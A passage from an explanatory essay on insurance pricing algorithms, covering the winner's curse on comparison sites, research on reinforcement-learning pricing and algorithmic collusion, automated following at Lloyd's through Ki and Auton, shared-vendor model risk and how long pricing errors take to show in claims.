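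The insurer can also keep a fixed set of test records and ask the vendor to score them again every month. If the scores change, the vendor has changed its model, and the insurer can ask why before it applies the new scores to customers. These tests don't let the insurer repair the model. The insurer can demand corrections, give the score less weight or stop buying it, but the vendor still decides how to calculate the score it sells to everyone else.

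## When insurers' pricing algorithms compete

One insurer's rating engine might classify the delivery driver as a courier and quote her €537.50, while a rival's engine does not detect her evening job and quotes €287.50. On a comparison site she will probably buy from the insurer that made the mistake. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the insurer that wins on price tends to be the one that most underestimated the cost. Capen, Clapp and Campbell coined the term in 1971 to explain why oil companies earned so little from drilling rights won at auction. The same problem arises in insurance, although there the lowest bid wins rather than the highest.

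### Why the cheapest quote is usually too cheap

The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of British actuaries, simulated the effect. Up to ten insurers compete for a risk whose true expected claims cost is 70. No insurer knows that figure, so each estimates it from its own data. Each aims for a loss ratio of 70%, so a perfect estimate would produce a quote of 100. The working party drew each quote from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 to represent estimation errors, so about two-thirds of quotes fall between 90 and 110. The customer always takes the cheapest quote. The working party repeated the sale 10,000 times.

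| Insurers competing | Average winning quote | Loss ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.99 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 94.39 | 74.2% |
| 3 | 91.51 | 76.5% |
| 10 | 84.57 | 82.8% |

Each insurer's quotes average 100 however many insurers compete, and an actuary who could compare them with the true cost would find them right on average. The insurer still loses money because it keeps the customers it undercharged, while the ones it overcharged go elsewhere. When a second insurer enters the market, the effect on the first is equivalent to a 5.6% price cut, even though the first has not changed its prices.

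A short formula gives nearly the same results as the simulation:

$$\text{average winning quote} = \mu - \sigma\,\xi_n$$

Here μ is the mean quote, σ is the standard deviation, and ξₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula subtracts because the expected minimum is −ξₙ. With μ = 100 and σ = 10, the average winning quote between two insurers is 100 − 10 × 0.564, or 94.36. For ten insurers, ξₙ is about 1.54 and the average winning quote is about 84.6.

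The same arithmetic applies to the 1,000 similar cars, for which the correct premium was €287.50. If ten insurers quote for each car with errors of 10%, the average winning premium is about €243. After commission and tax the insurer keeps €207, but it expects to spend €230 on claims and administration. It loses about €23 a policy, although every insurer aimed for a 5% profit.

Larger pricing errors make the winner's curse worse. With ten insurers and a standard deviation of 5, the loss ratio would be about 76%. With a standard deviation of 20, it would be about 101%, so claims alone would use up the whole premium. The curse could therefore be worse for a few insurers competing to cover an unusual factory, whose risk is harder to estimate, than for a dozen competing to cover ordinary cars.

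The winner's curse also depends on insurers making different mistakes. *Insurance Ratemaking and Auction Theory* (Smith, 2024) gives an example of two insurers quoting for an employer's workplace injury cover. The fair premium, per $100 of payroll, is $1.50 plus the average of two underwriters' estimates, each between 0 and 1. Each insurer sees only its own underwriter's estimate. If both quote $1.50 plus that estimate, the winning, lower quote averages about $1.83 while the fair premium averages $2.00, so the winner loses 8.3% on average.

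Smith then works out what the insurers would quote if each allowed for the other's behaviour. The quotes run from $2.00 to $2.50 instead of from $1.50 to $2.50. An insurer with the worst possible report adds nothing to its estimate, and one with the best possible report adds 50 cents, because a very favourable report is the most likely to be too favourable. Customers who look safest therefore pay the largest addition, whereas a flat safety margin would add the same amount to every policy.

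If the two underwriters always produced the same number, the winner's curse would disappear, because neither insurer could win through a private mistake. Buying the same data can reduce the curse by making insurers' errors more alike. When eight insurers requested Kenn Dahl's file from LexisNexis, for example, any error in it could have pushed all eight quotes in the same direction. But if a shared error makes a bad risk look good, whichever insurer wins the customer still loses money.

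The working party also used real quotes from the firm Consumer Intelligence. It built an imaginary comparison site, added household insurers in random order, and gave every customer to the cheapest. The loss ratio rose from 60% with one insurer to 97% with 39. Most of the increase came from the early additions, with the second insurer adding seven percentage points and the thirty-ninth only 0.2. For car insurance, the loss ratio rose from 90% with one insurer to 123% with 51.

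These figures probably overstate the winner's curse. They assume that the cheapest quote wins every sale, but Chapman estimated that it won about 60% of sales on comparison sites. The calculation also treats every low price as equally costly to the insurer, though some insurers can charge less because their running costs are lower. The data are also old. But the loss ratios rose as the simulation predicts, steeply at first and then more slowly, so the effect does not seem to depend on assuming a neat bell curve.

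### What an insurer can do about it

The obvious remedy is to charge more. The working party simulated this in a market of four insurers, where the loss ratio was 78.1%. When one insurer raised its quotes by 10% and the other three did nothing, its loss ratio fell to 75.3%. Dividing 78.1% by 1.1 would give 71.0%, but at the higher price the insurer won business only when it had made a larger mistake. Its market share fell from 25% to 8%.

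When the working party made one insurer's cost model more accurate by halving its standard deviation to 5, that insurer had a much better loss ratio than its rivals but sold fewer policies, because the others kept underbidding it by mistake. Its better loss ratio meant it could afford to cut prices. Against six less accurate rivals, a 4% discount restored its equal share of the market and still left it with a lower loss ratio than theirs.

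An insurer whose pricing model was twice as inaccurate as its competitors' had the highest loss ratio but also the largest market share, so anyone judging the models by sales would have chosen the worst one.

Insurers do eventually learn from their claims. In the working party's feedback-loop model, five insurers have competed for years, noticed that they were losing money, and raised their prices until the loss ratio returned to 70%. By the formula above, each would have raised its average quote by about 13%, and could have done so without knowing why its original prices were too low.

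This correction works only while the number of competitors stays the same. If the market grew from five insurers to ten, the formula would give a loss ratio of about 73%, even if nobody had changed a price or become worse at estimating costs. If some insurers left, the loss ratio would fall below 70%. The working party suggests that changes in the number of competitors alone could produce an underwriting cycle, in which insurance alternates between cheap and expensive years. It adds that the correction suits insurers that adjust a general price level, and would not work where an insurer prices each business customer on that customer's claims record. Even where the correction works, the insurer has to wait for the claims to arrive.

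### Software that learns which prices sell

Insurers on comparison sites usually adjust their premiums to the market by training statistical models on past quotes and using the predictions to choose a price. In *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning*, Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead tried reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward so that it learns which actions, in this case prices, earn the most reward. Two of the paper's authors worked for the British insurer esure, which supplied commercial data.

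Their description of the market explains why an insurer might want this. An insurer has to quote without knowing what its rivals are charging. It learns their prices only weeks later, and only as summaries such as the average of the five cheapest quotes. The delay is meant to discourage anti-competitive behaviour, but it also means the prices may be out of date, since insurers often make several targeted price changes in a week. Staff have to keep rebuilding their models of the market, sometimes every month.

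Learning by trial and error on the live site would be slow and dangerous. Customers may accept fewer than 2% of the quotes from even a successful product, and the software would learn little from the rest. It would also sell some policies at absurd prices while it experimented.

The researchers therefore trained it on a simulated market in two steps. They first used past quotes to build a conversion model, which estimates the probability that a customer will buy at a given price when the rivals' prices are known. They then had the pricing software choose a price for each simulated customer and rewarded it with the expected profit:

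$$\text{reward} = \text{probability of a sale} \times (\text{price} - \text{expected cost})$$

Suppose the insurer expects a policy to cost €230, ignoring commission. If 1% of customers would buy at €290, the reward at that price is 0.01 × €60, or €0.60 per quote. If 2% would buy at €270, the reward is 0.02 × €40, or €0.80, so the software learns to quote €270. Calculating the reward this way gives the software a useful signal from every quote, including the great majority that end without a sale.

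The software receives the customer's details but not the rivals' prices, just as it would on a live site. Those prices still affect what it learns, because the conversion model uses them to calculate the reward. The software can multiply the insurer's benchmark premium by between 0.7 and 1.3, which the paper describes as the range an insurer would typically consider.

The test used 35,000 simulated customers, 28,000 for training and 7,000 for evaluation. The new software earned more than five of the six alternatives, including an ordinary reinforcement learner rewarded only when it made a sale. Only a hypothetical competitor with perfect knowledge of the market earned more. Software that chose prices at random quickly lost money, which supports the decision not to let untrained software experiment on real customers.

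The simulated rivals never respond to the software's prices, so the test can't show what would happen if several insurers used it. The published formulas for the simulated market also set the average price of the sixth to tenth cheapest insurers by multiplying the top-five average by a random number centred on 1. For about half the customers, this would make those insurers cheaper on average than the top five, which cannot happen on a real site. In those cases the paper's sales formula makes a customer more likely to buy as the price rises above the top-five average. If the code follows the printed formulas, the comparison is weak evidence of how the software would perform with real customers.

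A more basic limitation of the reward is that it relies on the insurer's own estimate of the cost. Suppose the policy in the example will actually cost €280. Each sale at €270 then loses €10, whereas a sale at €290 would have made €10. The software still receives €0.80 per quote for choosing €270, because the reward is calculated from the mistaken estimate of €230. Underestimating the cost makes the margin look larger than it is, which leaves the software room to cut the price and win more of the customers on whom the insurer is losing money.

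The working party's analysis suggests correcting the cost estimate by assuming that the insurer has won the customer. The corrected estimate should be higher, because winning is evidence that other insurers expected larger claims. Treetanthiploet and colleagues do not build this correction into the reward. Their method aims to maximise profit as the insurer's existing models estimate it, so an insurer using it would have to correct those models first.

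### Could the algorithms learn to keep prices high?

The winner's curse pulls prices down, but economists who study pricing algorithms mostly worry that two firms' software could learn to keep prices high without anybody agreeing to it. In the best-known experiment, by Calvano and colleagues (2020), two simulated firms sell similar products whose cost stays the same, and each sets its price using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

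*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) describes the mechanism. Each firm's software keeps a table with one row for every combination of the two firms' last prices and one column for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell contains an estimate of the profit from charging that price after that combination. The software updates one cell each time it sets a price. At first it often picks prices at random, but later it mostly picks the price with the highest estimate.

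After about a million rounds, both firms in the experiment were charging more than the competitive price, at which neither could gain by changing its price alone. The researchers then forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, to check whether prices were high only because the software had learned badly. The other firm's software cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually climbed back. Economists regard this as collusion because the response removes the benefit of undercutting.

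Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, reproduced the pattern but doubted that it showed true collusion. When they forced one firm to raise its price, the other firm's software cut its price too, although that firm would have gained customers by leaving its price unchanged. They suspect that the software had just learned to return to a familiar price after a disturbance. When they held one firm's price just above the competitive level, the other reduced its price too little and lost most of its customers. They conclude that such software is easy to fool and would be a significant risk for any firm that used it without close supervision.

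The result also depends heavily on the two programs having trained together. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the firms' maximum joint profit. Programs that had trained together scored between 0.70 and 0.87. When programs from two different pairs, trained under identical conditions, competed with each other, average profits fell to about the competitive level. Each program had learned responses that worked with one particular partner. Against a rival with different costs, the score fell by 72% on average.

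High prices came back when the researchers let the programs keep learning, but only after a very long time. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, which the researchers consider too slow for a real market.

Grondin and colleagues found that two firms' programs also stopped sharing high profits when one stopped experimenting sooner than the other. The slower learner was still adapting, so it could exploit its rival's fixed behaviour. The researchers restored high prices with a more complex program that learned from both stored and recent observations, but they rewarded the version designed to collude partly for its rival's success. The result therefore doesn't show that a program told only to maximise its own profit would behave in the same way.

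The type of software also matters. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) found that Q-learning led to more collusion than newer methods based on neural networks. One of their simulated markets resembles a comparison site, in that the products are identical and the cheaper firm gets every customer. Only one of the programs tested there ever reached the competitive price, even though such a market might seem the hardest place to keep prices high. The others colluded or settled on two different prices, which the researchers attribute to poor exploration during training.

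Frick's experiment addresses the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. It uses soft actor-critic, a newer method that updates its estimates for similar prices together, whereas Q-learning updates them one at a time. Some pairs of algorithms learned to sustain high prices within 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If a round lasts an hour, that is about six years instead of more than a century.

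But collusion was far from guaranteed. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of the tests. In the rest, a firm could gain by undercutting, though usually only slightly. Profits averaged about 0.30 on the same scale, below Frick's benchmark of 0.40 for random pricing. The faster software makes collusion possible on a more realistic timescale, but a firm that installed it could not count on higher profits.

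Some evidence comes from real markets. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station had. The increase took a couple of years. Grondin and colleagues caution that stations may have introduced better pricing models at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of collusion. Petrol stations also post their prices on large signs, so rivals can respond within hours.

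### Which conditions hold in insurance

None of these experiments simulates insurance. They involve two firms, whereas a British comparison site may send a quote request to 150 brands. When there are only two firms, each can tell who cut its price and retaliate against that rival alone, but an insurer that cuts prices in response to one of dozens of competitors gives up profit against all of them.

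The firms in most of the experiments can also see each other's last price, whereas an insurer on a comparison site sees only a summary, weeks later. This makes retaliation harder, but Eschenbaum and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices does not always keep prices down. When they restricted each program to its own previous price, prices stayed high in some settings, mainly those with higher costs, even against an unfamiliar rival. The restriction had forced the programs to learn simpler patterns, which carried over better to new opponents. A program given only its own last price cannot detect that a rival has undercut it, so a competitor might be able to exploit it, but customers pay the higher price until one does.

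Unlike the simulated firms, which know what their product costs, insurers can only estimate the cost of covering each customer. If a rival's quote is 10% lower than usual, the rival may have started a price war or misjudged one driver. Errors of that size are routine in the working party's simulation. Software that retaliated against every low quote would often be responding to mistakes and selling underpriced policies.

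Time is a further obstacle. Frick notes that a round has to last long enough for a new price to affect sales and profits. Even if an insurer could see a change in its sales within a day, 50,000 rounds would take 137 years, and few insurance markets stay the same for even one year. An insurer can run far more rounds in a simulation, but its software would then have trained with the wrong partner, which is the problem that Eschenbaum and colleagues identified.

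On this evidence, separately designed pricing engines seem unlikely to learn to collude on a busy comparison site. The risk is greater when a market has few insurers or when several insurers use the same pricing supplier. A supplier that runs pricing for competing insurers could give them all similar software with the same settings, and might see current quotes that the insurers cannot. Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that authorities should watch for this kind of coordination in the design of the software. Grondin and colleagues cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission says existing law already covers shared pricing algorithms and agreements on their settings.

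### What an overseer inside one firm can see

An analyst who monitors an insurer's pricing engine can see every quote it makes, every policy it sells and, eventually, the claims on those policies, but not what other insurers estimated or the claims of customers who bought elsewhere. The winner's curse arises from how the insurer's estimates compare with its competitors', so the analyst can't detect it from any single quote.

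Monitoring its own prices can mislead a firm. The working party describes a simulated market with two insurers and a loss ratio of 74.2%, which two newcomers then enter. One of the original insurers cuts its prices by 8.6% to keep half the market. The other leaves its prices alone, so its monitoring predicts that its loss ratio will stay at 74.2%. The loss ratio of the first insurer's competitors instead rises to 80.0%. Until the claims come in, the main sign of trouble at the second insurer is a fall in sales, which could tempt its staff to cut prices too.

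Rising sales can also be a warning. The working party mentions HIH, an Australian insurer that expanded quickly by undercutting the market and later collapsed. The collapse had many causes, but the working party thinks HIH should have taken its rapid growth as a sign that its prices might be too low. An analyst could apply the same reasoning to a small group of customers. If the engine suddenly wins far more 24-year-old drivers in one city, and nobody decided to pursue them, the most likely explanations are that rivals have raised their prices or that the engine's prices don't account for something.

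The analyst can look for individual mistakes once the market summaries arrive. A policy sold at €287.50 when the five cheapest quotes averaged €480 is worth checking. Every week, the insurer could send an underwriter a sample of such cases and ask what information the other engines might have used. The underwriter would then spend time on the cases most likely to be mistakes, although these policies have already been sold and the insurer may have to honour the price until renewal.

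But underwriters don't automatically recognize the curse. The working party describes a familiar conversation in business insurance. Underwriters tell their actuaries that they deliberately dropped some very bad customers and lost some satisfactory ones only because a competitor offered a huge discount or "suicidal" terms. The actuaries accept this and lower their forecasts of claims. Meanwhile, the competitor's underwriters are telling their own actuaries the same story. Underwriters, like the software, are limited to one company's view of the market.

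Collusion would be even harder to notice from inside, because the analyst would see healthy margins and steady sales and have little reason to investigate. Frick could test for collusion because he controlled both firms' software and could freeze it, force a price cut and watch the response. An insurer can cut only its own prices, perhaps for a random group of customers, and check weeks later whether the market average fell and then recovered. Even a clear response would be weak evidence of collusion, since competing firms also respond to price cuts.

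A general rise in prices is ambiguous too. In the feedback-loop model, five insurers each raise their quotes by about 13% without colluding, because their claims have shown that the old prices were too low. Loss ratios should return to the target if insurers are only correcting for the winner's curse, but fall below it and stay there if they are colluding. An insurer can check its own loss ratio, but it would need everyone's to tell whether the whole market had changed.

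An overseer can learn more by examining how the firm built its software. The reward is written down, so the overseer can check whether it includes a rival's profit or market share, as it did in one of Grondin and colleagues' experiments. The overseer can also ask whether the supplier works for competitors, who chose the settings, and whether the software learns from competitors' data. None of this requires interpreting the engine's prices. The comparison site has the best data on the prices themselves, and a regulator could get similar data from the site or, in some places, from the prices that insurers must file.

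## Algorithms that follow another insurer's terms

Few insurers would want sole responsibility for a warehouse worth £500 million. At Lloyd's of London, insurers share such risks. Lloyd's is a marketplace of more than 100 syndicates, each in effect a separate insurer, which do business through brokers. The warehouse owner's broker first agrees a price and terms with one syndicate, the lead. The broker then offers the same deal to other syndicates, the followers, and each decides what share to accept. A document called the slip records the terms and each insurer's share, known as its line.

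Underwriters at Lloyd's have relied on other people's judgment since the market began more than 300 years ago. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* (2026), retired merchants in the seventeenth century led on voyages along their old trading routes, and underwriters who did not know the routes accepted their prices. Software can now make the follower's decision in seconds, without an underwriter asking whether the lead has judged this particular risk correctly.

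### Why following is easier to automate

The association describes lead insurers that help design the cover, employ risk engineers, manage claims and know a client's business well enough to need little explanation. For the warehouse, the lead might send an engineer, learn that a tenant has started storing lithium batteries, and insist on better sprinklers before agreeing a price. Such a negotiation would be hard to automate because the facts and the terms are both still changing.

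A follower receives a finished deal, with a price, a wording and the name of the lead, and mainly has to choose one number, the size of its line.

Followers also have a financial reason to automate that choice. Some brokers told the association that they expect interchangeable followers to accept less than the lead's price. If the lead's price implies a 70% loss ratio, a follower that gives a 5% discount should expect one of 73.7%, so it needs lower running costs to make the same profit. The association warns that traditional followers who repeat the lead's work face an "existential squeeze".

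But some of that repeated work is useful. A second estimate of the fire risk might differ from the first, which could reveal a mistake. A second check of the owner against the same sanctions list adds little if the lead did the first one properly. People in the market seem to recognise this difference. Those the association interviewed broadly welcomed less duplication but remained strongly opposed to "blind follow".

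### Ki's ten-second line

The best-known automated follower is Ki, which the Lloyd's insurer Brit developed with Google Cloud and University College London. According to *Ki* (2020), an announcement by Lloyd's, all of Ki's business was at first to come from risks that brokers had shown to Brit's own underwriters. Brit would add risks led by other syndicates as the model improved.

Ki (2024) says that a broker now agrees terms with a lead, then logs in to Ki's website and enters details of the risk. The slip must include at least one "nominated syndicate", which Ki recognises as a leader in that class of insurance. The algorithm, which draws on more than 50 machine-learning models, then decides how large a line to offer. According to Ki's *Algorithmic underwriting*, the decision depends on the risk itself, data from other companies, the kinds of business Ki wants and the policies it already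 has. The broker gets an answer in about ten seconds, compared with the two to three weeks that Ki calls common in the market.

Ki also promises brokers a line in eligible classes "every time", provided a nominated syndicate is on the slip. Taken literally, this means the algorithm's assessment of a warehouse affects how much Ki accepts but not whether it takes part, whereas an underwriter who disliked the batteries could decline the risk. The promise comes from promotional material, though, and Ki may well refuse some risks, for example when a compliance check fails.

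The nominated list matters because an insurer can lead a slip without having studied the risk. Insurers told the Lloyd's Market Association that they lead 43% of their premium on average. The association thinks that much of this comes from what it calls capacity leads, which lead only in a technical sense and barely influence the terms. A syndicate might be expert in refineries and still lead a slip for an American warehouse mainly because it had money available. A list organised by class of insurance would not distinguish a slip like that from one the syndicate led for its expertise, so the follower would need to know what the lead did on each slip.

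Other insurers now use their own capital to back business written with Ki's technology. Ki (2026) announced in April that Tokio Marine Kiln would join Beazley, QBE, Aspen, Travelers and Ki's own Syndicate 1618, making six syndicates. Ki managed $1.11 billion of premium in 2025, including over $200 million for its partners. Ki's total was less than 2% of the £59.8 billion that Lloyd's forecast for the market that year in *2025 Q4 Market Messages* (2025).

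Ki is part of a larger trend. Insurance Times cites a 2024 estimate by the Lloyd's Market Association that digitally enhanced underwriting, a broader category than automated following, brought in $5 billion, or 7% of Lloyd's premium for 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated that estimate since. The chief underwriting officer of Aegis London has suggested that insurers could write up to 60% of Lloyd's business on an automated follow basis, but this is one executive's guess about what is possible.

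### Auton and the broker's rules

A Ki user has to ask for a line on each risk, whereas Auton, which the broker McGill and Partners launched in December 2024, gives brokers follow capacity automatically. Insurance Times calls Auton the first fully digital auto-follow broker facility at Lloyd's. A facility is an agreement under which insurers commit in advance to take a share of a broker's business. Beazley's Smart Tracker syndicate leads Auton. McGill raised Auton's capacity to 25% in November 2025 and signed a partnership with the American insurer AIG in March 2026.

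In these arrangements, the insurer says which risks it wants, and the broker turns those preferences into rules. The broker's system then submits matching risks to the insurer or binds them on the insurer's behalf. Tessa Wardle of QBE, which uses similar arrangements, told Insurance Times, "We're not writing risk by risk, we're setting parameters and delegating authority".

This puts the insurer's people on the loop. They can study the parameters carefully, but they might not see the warehouse until after the cover has started, if at all. Under a facility, the broker's staff or software could decide whether old sprinklers that cover half the building satisfy a rule such as "accept warehouses with sprinklers". The broker also acts for the client and wants the slip fully subscribed. With Ki, the follower's own algorithm at least responds to each request.

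### One price or six

Suppose six insurers share the warehouse equally, and the correct premium is £1 million. Each estimates the premium independently with a standard deviation of 10%. If each charged its own estimate for its own sixth, the owner would pay the average of the six. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of that average is

$$\frac{10\%}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 4.1\%$$

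If the other five insurers take the lead's price, the typical error stays at 10%. The total premium is then wrong by more than £100,000 about a third of the time, compared with about one time in 70 when the insurers average six independent estimates.

Sharing the risk still limits each insurer's loss from a large fire to a sixth of the claim. But it doesn't correct an inadequate price, and if a lead habitually underprices warehouses, the same followers take on that error with every slip they join. The lead's price is also more likely to be too low than too high because of the winner's curse. If the broker chose the cheapest of three possible leads, the average price would be 8.5% too low, based on the earlier simulation.

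However, the calculation makes the traditional market look better than it was. Human followers at Lloyd's did not usually set their own prices either. They accepted or refused the lead's price, and their refusals carried information. Suppose each of the five followers makes its own estimate and refuses if that estimate is more than 10% above the lead's price.

| Lead's price | Chance that a given follower refuses | Chance that all five accept |
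|---|---:|---:|
| £1,000,000 (correct) | 16% | 42% |
| £850,000 (15% too low) | 74% | 0.1% |

At the low price, the broker should expect three or four refusals and might have to ask the lead for a higher price. If the followers copy the lead, all five accept in both cases, and a full slip is no longer evidence that the price is right.

The Lloyd's Market Association reports that followers have the least influence in a soft market, when insurers compete hard for business and prices fall. Brokers can then find more capacity than they need and reduce each insurer's share to fit, which the market calls signing down. If followers offer 130% of the cover required and one cautious insurer withdraws its 20%, the broker still has 110% and no reason to reopen the price. So automation removes a check that was already weak in soft markets, although an underwriter who refused an underpriced risk still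 protected her own syndicate.

### What a follower's own model can restore

Software that follows a lead insurer can still calculate its own price and reduce its line when the lead's price looks too low. It can do so on thousands of slips that no underwriter would have time to read. In an undated description on the Lloyd's website, Ki says it does something similar, pricing every risk and performing all compliance checks before it quotes.

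Ki's software also has access to every policy Ki has written and every quote still awaiting an answer. If brokers ask for lines on nine warehouses beside the same river in one morning, it could in principle shrink the later lines to limit Ki's losses from a single flood. A human follower might not know what a colleague had quoted an hour earlier, so the algorithm could make better decisions here than the people it replaces. Separate teams of underwriters and portfolio managers monitor the results and can adjust what the algorithm does.

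All of this is Ki's own account. It leaves out how often Ki's price differs from the lead's and how much the line shrinks when it does, and both figures are needed to judge the check. Ki (2024) cites its financial results as support. In 2023, claims and expenses came to 89.7% of premiums, and Ki made a profit of $101 million. These results are good, but they cover only one year and, since Ki only follows, partly reflect how well the leads priced the business.

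Where Ki has less data on a risk, it gives its algorithm less freedom to vary the size of the line. This is a sensible way to prevent large lines based on little data, but it also makes Ki depend more on the lead's judgment for the risks its own models are least able to assess.

A separate price is useful only if it is independent of the lead's. A model will tend to agree with the lead if it receives the lead's quote as an input or learned from slips that the same leads had priced. Ki trained its risk-selection models on its own data and Brit's. It also buys data from outside firms, which can include satellite data about individual properties. Satellite data could correct a mistake about the building's size but wouldn't reveal the batteries inside.

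A follower could test fairly cheaply whether its model is independent of the leads. Each month it could give an underwriter a sample of slips with the lead's name and price removed and ask for an estimate. If the model's figures were close to the leads' while the underwriter's often differed from both, the insurer would have reason to suspect that the model was just copying the leads. The underwriter could be wrong, which only later claims could show.

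Ki's chief executive, Mark Allan, told Insurance Insider, for *Algorithms and the future of underwriting teams*, that the market will still need lead underwriters to review risks and provide tailored expertise. But 65% of respondents to the Lloyd's Market Association's survey expected fewer leads within five to ten years, partly because expert teams are expensive. Several brokers thought three to five leads willing to quote would usually be enough in each specialised type of insurance, while others in the market wanted 10 to 15. With only three leads, one team's blind spot could affect a large part of the business that followers accept automatically.

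### What Lloyd's and the regulator expect

Lloyd's approves its syndicates' business plans, so it can restrict followers that do no work of their own. In May 2025, Rachel Turk, then its chief underwriting officer, said of large facilities that cover several classes of insurance, "We will not allow passive followers" (Carrier Management, 2025). A syndicate that wants to join one cannot rely on the lead's infrastructure. Ideally, Turk said, it would have a separate team with enough actuarial and data expertise to understand the business and its effect on the syndicate's other policies. The syndicate must also decide in advance what results would make it consider leaving.

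Her slides for that quarter, *Q2 Lloyds Market Message 2025* (2025), add that Lloyd's will impose restrictions on firms that cannot show they have these capabilities. This tests whether a syndicate has people who can challenge a lead, but doesn't require anyone to do so on a particular warehouse. The warning about passive followers also does not directly cover an algorithm that takes lines one slip at a time.

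Lloyd's also wants the growth. Turk told InsuranceAsia News, in *On a knife-edge, but not a soft market*, that facilities bring in business Lloyd's would not otherwise get and "will happen whether we like them or not". By the fourth quarter of 2025, Lloyd's was describing structured solutions in its slides as a huge opportunity and predicting that pure follow models would struggle as facilities grew. It also listed the speed at which property insurance prices were falling as a concern. Falling prices make automatic following riskier, because a follower tied to the lead's terms accepts each reduction too.

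The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of British insurers. In *Insurance Supervision*, a letter to chief executives, two of its directors, Truran and Khan (2026), expect delegated underwriting to keep growing in the London market. They warn that it could lead to inadequate pricing and claims reserves if firms do not oversee it properly, and they observe that firms' reasons for using it are not always clear. They want insurers to monitor these arrangements and consider how they would exit unprofitable ones.

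The letter doesn't mention algorithmic followers, but the Lloyd's Market Association counts algorithmic follow facilities as delegated authority, so the warning seems to apply to them. Truran and Khan also report that some London firms need to improve the quality of their data on what they insure. An algorithm that limits exposure across a whole portfolio would depend on the quality of those records.

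### When insurers share a vendor

Insurers can lose independent opinions even when each calculates its own price, if they all calculate it with the same model. Suppose six insurers buy a fire model from one vendor. The vendor's error has a standard deviation of 8%, and each insurer adds an independent error of its own with a standard deviation of 6%. Any one insurer's error is still 10%, since 8² + 6² = 10². For the average of n insurers, it is

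$$\sqrt{8^2 + \frac{6^2}{n}}\;\%$$

With six insurers this gives 8.4%, about twice the 4.1% from six fully independent estimates. With 100 insurers it would still be just over 8%, because adding insurers reduces only the errors they don't share. If the vendor released a faulty update, all the insurers that installed it could misprice warehouses in the same way within days.

The refusals in the earlier table would also become less useful as a check. If the lead and the followers use the same fire model, a price that is too low because of the vendor's mistake will look fair to all of them, even if each follower checks it.

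Ki's platform may already combine dependence on a lead with dependence on a vendor. Six syndicates provide capital, but they all reach brokers through one company's technology. Ki says it can target each partner's appetite, and Tokio Marine Kiln offers capacity only in selected classes. Such limits would control how much each partner loses from an error, but the partners would have six separate estimates of the risk only if each also brought its own model.

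Insurers are tempted to buy the technology because many would find it hard to build. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a survey published in May 2025, which found that the use of AI and machine learning at Lloyd's was still at an early stage. Mark Gregson of McGill told Insurance Times that most insurers cannot yet apply algorithmic underwriting, though McGill benefits if they use its facility instead. James Slaughter of the insurer Apollo, which runs its automated following with a technology company called Artificial, told Insurance Insider that the partnership meant "we don't have to find the data scientists and the data engineers". Not having to hire them is a saving, but an insurer would want such people if it suspected that the vendor's model was wrong.

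Truran and Khan list reliance on outside suppliers among the existing problems that AI makes worse. They do not say how many insurers depend on the same model, and an insurer can't easily find out because it doesn't know its competitors' suppliers. The PRA could ask every firm which models it uses to set prices, then add up the premium that depends on each. A follower could start by asking the lead on each of its slips which vendor's model it used, and recording how much of its own business relies on the same one.

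## How long a pricing error runs before it is found

Insurers that share a faulty fire model may not discover the fault until buildings burn. An insurer collects the premium when it sells a policy, but the claims that show whether the premium was high enough arrive over the following year or, for serious injuries, much later. Software does little to shorten that wait and lets an insurer sell far more policies in the meantime.

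### Waiting for enough claims

A few early claims tell an insurer very little, because a run of bad luck looks the same as a bad price. Actuaries' classical standard for "enough" claims is that the observed claim frequency should have a 90% chance of falling within 5% of the true one. If claims happen independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so an insurer expecting n claims should see a standard deviation of √n. About 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The insurer therefore needs 1.645√n to be no more than 5% of n, which gives

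$$n = \left(\frac{1.645}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}082$$

Suppose a car insurer expects 6 claims a year from every 100 policies. It needs about 18,000 policy-years to produce 1,082 claims, where a policy-year is one policy in force for one year. The insurer launches a new pricing model and sells 1,000 annual policies a day. After t days it has sold 1,000t policies, which have been in force for t/2 days on average, so it has accumulated

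$$\frac{1{,}000\,t \times t/2}{365}\ \text{policy-years}$$

After about 115 days and 115,000 sales, the insurer has provided 18,000 policy-years of cover, only about 16% of what it has sold. If the price is too low, most of the losses are still to come.

That calculation covers only the number of claims, but their cost also varies, from a scratched door to a written-off car. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is twice their average (a coefficient of variation of 2), the insurer needs five times as many claims (1 + 2²) to estimate the risk premium with the same precision. The wait rises to about 257 days.

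Both figures are optimistic. They assume steady sales, no cancellations and no seasonal pattern in accidents. They also assume the insurer hears about every claim on the day of the accident and knows its cost immediately. If customers took 30 days to report each claim, the insurer would find the error 30 days later, after selling another 30,000 policies.

Large errors show up sooner. An insurer would need 57 days to estimate the frequency within 10%, and only 29 to estimate it within 20%. Errors in small groups take much longer to find. If a group makes up 2% of sales, or 20 policies a day, the insurer needs nearly three years to estimate its frequency within 5%.

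The insurer also has to know which group to examine, because the extra claims from a few undetected couriers disappear in the overall total.

A price can also go wrong gradually. If repair costs rise by 1% a month and the model stays the same, claims cost about 6% more than it estimates after six months, but the average over the whole period is only about 3% more. In *The Risks of Thinking Machines*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, the consultant Srivathsan Karanai Margan calls this kind of deterioration silent risk, because nothing happens that would prompt anyone to act.

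### What an insurer can check within hours

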